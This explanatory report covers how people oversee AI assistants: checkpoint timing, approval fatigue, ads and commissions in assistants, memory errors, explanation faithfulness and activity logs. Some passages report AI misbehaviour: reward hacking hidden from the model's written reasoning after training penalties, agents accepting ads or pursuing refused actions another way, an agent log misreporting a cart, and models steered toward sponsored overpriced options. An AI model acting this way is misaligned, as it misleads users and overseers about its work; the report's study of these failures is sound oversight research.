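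For example, suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of an eight-step shopping task with 20-second steps. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds, because it hasn't started the other four. The extra check saves the agent 80 seconds, minus the time the user spends on it, but saves nothing if the mistake is at step 8.

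The best checkpoints also depend on which steps are risky. In a five-step example in the paper, the steps have a 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% chance of success, and every check, inspection or repeated step takes the same time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the program schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, skipping step 4.

In a test of the method, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. With the extra checkpoints, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5% less time. Tasks took about 29% less time when the mistake came early, 2% less when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more when it came late. Of the participants, 39 preferred having the extra checkpoints.

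These results probably overstate the time an everyday user would save. Every task in the main comparison contained a mistake, and checkpoints only add time to a task without one. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of such tasks would have no mistakes, and a better agent would make fewer. Participants also watched the agent work, so a faster repair saved them waiting time. Someone who hands over a booking and goes into a meeting doesn't mind if the agent takes another minute, but a checkpoint might hold up the booking for an hour until they see it.

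The model includes only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors such as money and risk, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. For the Denver trip, the assistant would then confirm the date and airport early, because everything else depends on them, and confirm again before payment. Checks between those two points would matter much less.

Participants did not always judge correctly when checks were needed. Some wanted few checks on shopping tasks because these seemed trivial, though the agents often got them wrong. A model based on actual error rates would schedule more checks on shopping than people expect, which they may find annoying.

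### More approvals, less attention

People who use an agent for a long time often stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, during about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages).

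Anthropic's explanation is that as users gain experience, they stop approving every step and let the agent run, interrupting it when something looks wrong. The numbers also fit other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder work, which needs more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to automate from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

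Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

All these figures concern coding, where a programmer can usually test the work and undo a bad change before anyone else sees it. Watching and interrupting works much less well for an assistant that sends emails and buys tickets, because by the time the traveller sees its sharp reply to her colleague, the email has already been sent.

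Requiring approval for each action also has a weakness, because some people stop reading the requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because some people may not notice or admit the change. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another said they had stopped caring about the requests because they were so similar.

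The paper also cites a report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful and careless users can have the same approval rate, so this figure alone doesn't show that users trust the assistant. If 7 of 100 requests are harmful, a user who reads them all and refuses only the harmful ones approves 93. A user who clicks "allow" 93% of the time without reading also approves about 93, but refuses only about 0.5 of the 7 harmful ones on average.

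An assistant that learned from these clicks could make things worse by treating 50 quick approvals as a standing preference. It would then stop asking because the user had stopped reading. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against this. A safer design would ask her whether she wants to give it standing permission, for instance to accept any calendar change that affects only her.

Fatigue also changes the act-or-ask rule, because a user who barely reads the questions has a low *s*. For the meeting that would cost $5 to move wrongly, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure, provided the user catches every mistake when asked. If she catches half, the threshold falls to 60%. If she catches one in five, a question saves at most $1 and costs $1, so asking has no net benefit. Needless questions therefore make later, necessary ones less useful. Over the same range, the threshold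 for the $400 ticket falls only from 99.75% to 98.75%, so the assistant should save its questions for actions like that.

Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote rules blocked less overreach than those who decided on each action themselves or had a model review it. They had mostly chosen "ask" in their rules, so the decisions came back to them during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach when it came up.

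People pay more attention to risky requests. In the survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether an action can be undone, and how. They also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach, after an interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on another way. If the Denver traveller refuses a $400 fare, she probably doesn't want her assistant to find the same flight for $400 on another site.

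The respondents were software professionals, recruited partly through contacts and social media, who described their own habits. People who use an assistant for shopping and email may behave differently, but they have less training in spotting a dangerous request.

### Counting unauthorised acts and unfinished errands together

A fair test has to measure both unauthorised acts and completed errands, because an assistant can avoid every unauthorised act by doing nothing and can finish more errands by never stopping to ask. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) measure both for consumer assistants in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. However, they work for Wajo, which designed the test and also designed and sells Fo, one of the products tested, so outsiders need to repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

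The test takes place in a simulated world of shops, restaurants, landlords and friends, with a simulated user who answers the assistant's questions. Some tasks contain traps. The user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without having approved sending it, so the assistant should ask first. In the matching control task, the user does want the message sent, so an assistant that refuses to send anything fails. Other traps test whether the assistant repeats something private in a group email. A separate set of errands measures whether the assistant completes them despite setbacks, such as a vendor who doesn't reply.

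The researchers ran OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant; Fo, with and without its guardrails (checks that run before an action takes effect); and three language models with a one-sentence instruction to act for the user.

| Assistant | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Control runs passed | User replies per trap run | User replies per control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
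| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | – | – |

With the guardrails on, Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the software held each message and asked the user. This kind of check doesn't depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, so it can work even when the model is overconfident. However, the privacy guardrail sometimes removed details the user wanted to share, such as her travel dates.

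Several things limit the comparison. OpenClaw lacked some of Fo's tools, such as a list for tracking open tasks, which accounts for some of its unfinished errands. The simulated user made the wrong decision 11% of the time, but the researchers excluded the runs where this changed a grade. They hadn't measured how often their AI grader agreed with human graders, but they read every violation it flagged.

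Fo did better on the traps but interrupted the user more. On the control tasks, where the user's answer was always yes, the simulated user replied to Fo 0.42 times per run and to Claude Opus 5.5 0.16 times. Replies are a rough measure of questions, because the user also answered reports, and some of Fo's advantage came from removing private details instead of asking. As a rough estimate, if half of a person's errands were traps, they would send Fo about 3.5 extra replies for each violation it avoided compared with Claude Opus 5.5. If only one errand in a hundred were a trap, they would send nearly 140. If each reply cost the person $1, sending 140 would be worth it to avoid buying the wrong $400 ticket, but not to avoid an email mistake that a $5 apology would fix.

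## What do users need to know about the basis of a recommendation?

The Denver traveller also needs a hotel for Monday night. Her assistant says, "I recommend the Pinecrest, which costs $209 and is a five-minute walk from your meeting." Even if both facts are true and the assistant has good reason to be confident in them, she can't tell whether she would have picked this hotel herself. The answer leaves out the *basis* of the recommendation, meaning the evidence, assumptions, user data, rejected options and commercial interests that shaped it.

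### Six things that could change her mind

An explanation should include anything that could change a reasonable user's decision. *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, a position paper (Jang and Sundar, 2026), argues that agents should explain what they don't know, what they assume, which sources they rely on and where their output is most likely to be unreliable. When an assistant recommends a purchase, the user may also need to know which of their personal data it used, which options it rejected and who earns money from the choice. The example below shows how this list might apply to the Pinecrest, an invented hotel.

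| What she might need to know | The Pinecrest | Could it change her decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence and its age | Price from this morning, reviews from the past year | Probably not |
| What the assistant didn't check | Whether reception is open at 11:30 pm, when she arrives | Yes |
| Assumptions about her wishes | She would pay more to walk to the meeting | Yes |
| Personal data or memory | She asked for a quiet room on two earlier trips | Probably not |
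| Rejected options | An equally well-rated hotel ten minutes away by taxi, for $149 | Yes |
| Who gains | The assistant's maker earns a commission on the Pinecrest but not on the cheaper hotel | Yes |

Two more sentences would cover everything marked "yes":

"I assumed you'd pay more to be within walking distance of your meeting, but an equally well-rated hotel ten minutes away by taxi costs $60 less. I haven't checked whether the Pinecrest's reception is open at 11:30 pm. We earn a commission on the Pinecrest but not on the cheaper hotel."

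What the assistant can leave out depends on the case. If the hotel had changed owners since its newest review, the assistant should mention the review's age. If she had wanted quiet rooms only because she was travelling with a baby, the assistant should mention that it was relying on a remembered preference.

If she knows about the commission, she can see that the maker profits from the assistant's guess that she would rather walk, which is a good reason to make that choice herself. The commission doesn't show that the assistant picked the Pinecrest for the money, since the closest hotel may well be the best one.

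Software can fill in some of these details from its own records, such as the time of the price check and the commission. The assumption is harder to report accurately, because a model's explanation of its choice may not match what produced that choice.

### Ads and checkout in the main assistants

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on the Free and Go plans, but not for users on Plus or more expensive plans (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By 31 August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October, the company added a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

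OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidate ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Advertisers compete in an auction that also factors in each ad's relevance. In most campaigns, advertisers now either pay per click or aim their bids at outcomes. OpenAI says advertisers never see the chats and get only totals, such as the number of clicks.

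OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes reports that the system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, which supports this claim. But an ad can affect a user's decision without changing the answer. In *Advertise in ChatGPT*, a page for advertisers, OpenAI offers to reach people as they "compare choices, and make decisions".

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared what the main companies said about ads and shopping as of May 2026.

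| Product | Ads or shopping features | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers on the Free and Go plans | Ads carry labels and don't influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, matched to the whole conversation | An "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews (AI summaries in search) | Ads above, below and, in some markets, inside the summary | Ads come from Google's existing auctions |
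| Meta AI | A shopping mode | Chats may help personalise ads on Meta's apps; nothing on whether companies can pay for a place in the chat |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the chat | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads, no influence from advertisers and no unsolicited product placement |

The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the company Smartly was helping to build ads for ChatGPT that talk with the user. Such ads could make it harder for users to tell advertising from advice.

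Checkout inside the chat can create a conflict of interest even without ads. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have all built this feature. If a company takes a share of each sale, it gains when the user buys through its own system instead of elsewhere, or buys today instead of waiting. A promise that nobody can pay for a better ranking doesn't rule out that conflict.

Outsiders have begun to check where ads appear and who sees them. Lurie and colleagues collected 3,602 ads using 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that ChatGPT kept ads below the response and separate from its text, as OpenAI says it does. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts simulating people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of income, so an extra $50,000 would lower them by about 64% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈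 0.36). This doesn't show that OpenAI targets people by income, and this kind of audit can't show whether commercial interests affected the wording of an answer.

### Do people notice steering, and do labels help?

If a company let sponsors influence the answers, most users probably wouldn't notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly chose one book in five to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

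| How the participant shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

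Only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias when a chatbot promoted books openly but without labels. Those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Listing sponsored books first had little effect compared with having the chatbot argue for them. This suggests that keeping ads out of the answer, as OpenAI says it does, protects users more than labelling a recommendation that a sponsor has influenced.

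The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so they don't show that labels have no effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent before the conversation made it less persuasive. Both results are consistent with a modest benefit from disclosure.

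Steering participants toward sponsored books probably did little harm in the book experiment, because those books were chosen at random and so were about as good as the others. When participants could swap their book for $1, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Users would lose more if they were steered to a hotel that paid for recommendations because it was overpriced.

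Wu and colleagues tested a more harmful kind of steering by gently nudging 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) then found that users can counter this with a short request for a table. The best request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

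A table probably helps, as long as it includes the cheaper option, because it shows the two prices side by side. Unlike a "Sponsored" label, it also gives the user an alternative to choose. For the Denver traveller, seeing the $149 hotel may therefore be more useful than learning about the commission, although neither experiment compared the two kinds of disclosure.

In both experiments, researchers instructed the models to favour sponsors. The results show what a company could do with such models, including a shop or travel site that builds its own assistant on one of them, but they don't show that ChatGPT or Claude favours sponsors today.

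### Paid links in the tools that agents use

Paying for an ad-free plan doesn't remove every commercial interest, because an agent may get its options from tools whose owners earn money from what the user chooses. Many agents call outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent looking for a hotel might query a travel company's MCP server and get back a list of hotels, some with links that earn the company a commission. The language model then writes its answer from the list, and may leave out a label that marks a hotel as sponsored.

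*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of ads in 579 (0.57%). It collected 6,499 ads from 226 of those servers and checked what each ad disclosed.

| What the ad disclosed to the agent | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| A label saying it was sponsored | 9.3% |
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| Why the tool selected it | 5.5% |
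| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

About 65% of the links also hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the tool owner's site. Most of the ads that the researchers could trace to a tool's owner were affiliate links, which pay a commission if the user buys. The owner may have added such a link to a result it would have shown anyway, so a commission doesn't always mean the list is biased.

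The 0.57% figure probably understates how common these ads are, since the researchers couldn't test servers that require a login. It also doesn't show how often a user's agent encounters an ad, because they didn't weight servers by popularity. A few heavily used travel or shopping tools could account for more of those encounters than thousands of obscure ones.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each ad in MCP results include fields for the sponsor, the reason for selecting the ad, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The assistant's app could then show these details next to the ad, whatever the model wrote. This would make disclosure more reliable, but only if tool owners filled in the fields honestly.

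### What shopping agents favour

An assistant can also choose badly when nobody has paid it to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and had AI agents pick one for a typical person. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, number of reviews and badges to measure the effect of each.

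They estimated a number *β* for each feature, which is positive if the feature makes an agent more likely to choose a product. If an agent would otherwise choose a product with probability *p*, adding the feature changes this to

*pe*^*β* / (1 − *p* + *pe*^*β*)

The table applies this to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The rows on position are approximate because they don't account for the product that moves down to make room.

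| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Move from bottom row to top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Move to top row, with "Sponsored" badge | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" badge, which most users would probably approve of. But a seller who buys an ad usually gets a better position too, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 the benefit of that position far outweighed the effect of the badge. Moving a product to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price.

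In a real shop, a place in the top row or an "Overall Pick" badge may indicate quality, so favouring those products can be reasonable. Here, neither indicated quality, because the researchers assigned them at random. The agents also missed some easy choices. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated one about 29% of the time.

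Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge. A user who cares about price should therefore say so, even if it seems obvious.

All these models date from 2025, and the details can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. Pouryousef and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which position and promotional wording still affected agents' choices. In one, by Wadi and Ma, agents avoided sponsored items less when they were told they were working for a booking platform. Whom an assistant works for may therefore matter to the user even if no particular hotel has paid.

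Websites can also steer agents through their design. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance. The agents often didn't recognise the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. One agent, running on GPT-4o, agreed to personalised advertising without asking the user because it took this to be a required step. Human supervision helped, but the people supervising sometimes focused too narrowly and missed things themselves.

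If the Denver assistant looked only at the first eight of 60 hotels, it should say so, because hotels may have paid the booking site to appear first. It should also mention anything it agreed to along the way, such as cancellation insurance or marketing emails.

### Memory as a basis for advice

Assistants that remember their users can give better advice with fewer questions. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, defines personalisation as working out what the user wants without having to ask. But a remembered preference can shape the answer without the user seeing it, whereas a question shows her what the assistant is unsure about. If she wanted a kitchen on a family holiday, the assistant might rule out good hotels that don't have one when she needs a room for a one-night business trip.

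*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mistake with four simulated users. Each had 99 sessions with an assistant over a simulated four months. The users had preferences about how the assistant should help, such as whether it should confirm before acting, and some of these differed between work and private life. Five of each user's preferences changed during that time.

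Memory systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages were no better at choosing the right behaviour than having no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong. Even with the right preference available, the assistant sometimes fell back on its default behaviour. The test didn't cover hotel preferences, but confusing a user's preferences for work trips with those for family trips would also mean applying preferences where they don't belong.

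Some controls let users see and change what a company has stored. ChatGPT's ad settings, for example, show a history of ads and a list of interests. Users can delete this data, turn off personalised ads, or stop the ad system from using past chats and memory. But these settings only apply to ads, so turning them off wouldn't correct a mistake about kitchens that affects ChatGPT's answers.

It would be more useful for an assistant to mention a remembered preference when it affects a recommendation: "I only looked at hotels with a kitchen, because you wanted one in April." The user can correct that in one reply, without searching through settings for a mistake she doesn't know about. The assistant then has to store the correction with its context, so that it doesn't rule out hotels with kitchens for her next family holiday.

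### How much is worth saying

Explaining every choice would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, since most choices are minor and people have limited attention. Qiu and Mei note that users can benefit when a system picks out relevant products for them, even if someone profits. Jang and Sundar warn that too much explanation can make oversight worse, and criticize ChatGPT's agent mode for listing too many steps for users to review. People may stop reading disclosures that rarely matter, as they may with approval requests.

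The rule for when to ask a question also works for disclosures. A sentence is worth including if

*qG* > *r*

where *q* is the chance that it changes the user's decision, *G* is how much better off she would then be, and *r* is the cost of reading it. Suppose reading a sentence costs the traveller 10 cents' worth of time. If there is a 30% chance that she would prefer the cheaper hotel, and she would be $40 better off after paying for a taxi, mentioning it is worth $12 on average. For a tube of toothpaste, a 5% chance of saving 50 cents is worth only 2.5 cents, so the assistant should just buy it.

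Assistants should therefore explain recommendations in more detail when the stakes are higher, as Jang and Sundar also argue. They should also give more detail when there is a conflict of interest, because a commission makes it more likely that another option would suit the user better. Since the company earning the commission is badly placed to judge whether it's worth mentioning, a rule that the assistant always discloses payments would be safer.

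Small conflicts of interest can also add up. If an assistant makes 200 small purchases a year and commissions lead it to overpay by 50 cents each time, the user loses $100, even though each loss is too small to justify a separate disclosure. A monthly summary of purchases and commissions would address this without interrupting her 200 times.

### What the law requires

Pouryousef and colleagues summarise the main advertising rules. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to disclose ads plainly, where people will notice. In the EU, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people know that something is an ad, who is behind it and why it was shown to them. Whether this covers a particular assistant depends on whether the assistant counts as an online platform.

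These rules assume that the user sees the ad next to its label. If an agent reads a list of sponsored hotels and recommends one, the user may never see the label. Many of the ads in the MCP study already lacked the required information before a model could leave it out.

The EU's AI Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure does little to reveal the basis of a recommendation, and most people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of the participants who saw no AI label still said they had been talking to a chatbot.

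EU data protection law gives people the right to get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including what an assistant remembers, and to have mistakes corrected. This helps a user who suspects a problem and is willing to make a request, but it doesn't show her which memory affected tonight's hotel recommendation. None of these rules specifically requires the assistant to mention the $149 hotel, the reception desk it didn't check, or its guess that she would rather walk.

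## Do stated reasons, sources and activity logs help users catch errors?

When the Denver traveller asks why the assistant chose the Pinecrest, it answers that the hotel is a five-minute walk from her meeting. That may not be the real reason. The assistant may, for instance, have picked the hotel because it came first in a booking site's list. Even if it is the real reason, it may sound so sensible that she doesn't think to check whether reception will be open when she arrives.

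An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems) and utility (whether it helps people do what they are trying to do). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or useful.

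Users can check some claims even when the explanation isn't faithful. The traveller can confirm the five-minute walk on a map, whatever led the assistant to recommend the hotel. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that language models' default explanations give reasons to believe an answer, but don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. Users can check the facts in such an explanation, but can't rely on it to find out whether a commission influenced the choice.

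### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Researchers can test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful by asking it the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful account should mention the hint.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with them. Without hints, it picks the answer that the hint would favour on 20 questions. With hints, it picks that answer on the same 20 and on 50 more. If its written reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 50 cases, the disclosure rate is 30%. In the other 35, the reasoning might support the hinted answer on its merits, and a reader could not tell that the hint mattered.

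A model may also change its answer when someone repeats the same question. Researchers therefore need to repeat the questions without hints to see how many of the 50 switches could be due to chance. Even a perfect score would cover only the influences that the researchers planted.

The same method could test the reasons an assistant gives for hotel recommendations. A tester could offer the assistant two similar hotels, attach a commission to one, and then move the commission to the other. If the assistant recommends whichever hotel carries the commission but always cites location, its stated reason is unfaithful. A traveller who sees only one recommendation can't detect this.

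Researchers can also measure what influenced a recommendation without using the model's own explanation. Sun describes methods that delete or mask words in the input and measure how much the output changes. If deleting her request for a quiet room doesn't change the recommendation, that request probably wasn't decisive. But this test can miss factors that contributed. If the Pinecrest's location and its reviews would each have been enough, deleting only one changes nothing, even though both supported the choice.

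### How training can hide the real reason

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. A reader can notice the shortcut if the model's written reasoning mentions it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, making it less likely to mention them.

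According to the main results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning could have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

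In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the scoring, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention fewer of them. The penalised run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and at the end the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. Reading it would therefore have caught many of them, but reasoning that mentioned no shortcut would have been weak evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty affected the reasoning by accident, and they use the case to show why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there.

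Reasoning can become unfaithful even if nobody penalises mentions of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced earlier experiments with open models and added a common training penalty that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but its reasoning described actually solving the problem. Perhaps the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty kept mentions of it out of the reasoning while the reward led to shortcuts in the solutions.

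These experiments suggest a risk for assistants that recommend products, although they didn't involve shopping. If a company trained its assistant to stop giving "the sponsor pays us" as a reason, the assistant might mention sponsors less but still be influenced by them just as much.

### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Even a true explanation helps only if people use it well. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. They then gave 308 people hard questions with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and included clickable sources.

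Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made people follow right answers somewhat more often, though the effect was smaller than that of explanations, and made them follow wrong answers less often. Both features made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions, so a person's confidence or lack of questions would not show whether an explanation had helped or misled them.

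People followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was none. In the Denver case, the assistant might write that the Pinecrest has a 24-hour reception and, two sentences later, that guests must collect their keys before the desk closes at 11 pm. The traveller can see that one of these is wrong without knowing anything about hotels. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't deliberately added the contradictions, so the effect may be partly due to those particular questions.

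If developers train models to write smoother explanations, they could remove this clue without removing the mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for the user instead.

A source helps users catch an error only if they open it. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* tested whether hedging makes people more likely to do so. Six people saw quiz answers with a "View Source" button. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and the source either supported the answer or was about something else. People opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

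This was a pilot study presented at a workshop, and its figures seem inconsistent. Overall, people accepted 55% of answers with unrelated sources. If they accepted only 16% after opening the source, they must have accepted nearly every answer whose unrelated source they hadn't opened. By the same calculation, they accepted about 62% of answers whose supporting source they hadn't opened. There's no obvious reason for this gap, because people couldn't tell whether a source was relevant before opening it. The results are weak evidence that the idea works, though they justify testing it on more people.

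*Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) studied how people verify an agent's answers in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who verified answers through the agent's own explanations reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked the sources. Those who used the explanations also found the process more seamless, perhaps because they could stay in the conversation.

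Asisof and colleagues' result can be reconciled with Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations increase reliance, because the two studies looked at different situations. Kim and colleagues measured what happens when an explanation simply appears, and many people may only skim it. Asisof and colleagues compared people who were actively verifying, and someone who reads an explanation critically may well find reasons to doubt the answer. Lower reliance isn't necessarily more appropriate, though.

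### Real conversations

Outside experiments, assistants' answers often include no source to open. In Biswas and Lin's logs, users questioned 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. About 32% of those answers used phrases that appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. An answer such as "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" sounds well supported, but the user still has to find the notice to check the deadline.

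The software that counted appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time in a small check. After correcting for this, there were still about 16 appeals to authority for every web address. The saved conversations may also have lost some links. In Perplexity's records, 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached.

Hedging was also much less strongly associated with checking in these conversations than in the six-person pilot. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who went ahead without asking was only 10% higher when the answer contained hedges, after adjusting for topic, length and other factors. One possible reason is that clicking a button takes a second, whereas typing "Where does it say that?" takes longer and sends the question back to the system that made the claim. Participants in an experiment may also be more suspicious than ordinary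 users.

Users questioned answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, they questioned 71% or more of the answers. Sceptical conversations were more common when users wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

### Activity logs

An AI agent that takes actions for users can show them what it did as well as why. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that controls a web browser, lists its plan and actions, with summaries and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use the system and found that the employees missed small mistakes with real consequences.

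In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which affected six people, occurred when the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of them noticed but still didn't work out the right answer.

A log can also be wrong. One participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Checking the cart would have revealed the mistake.

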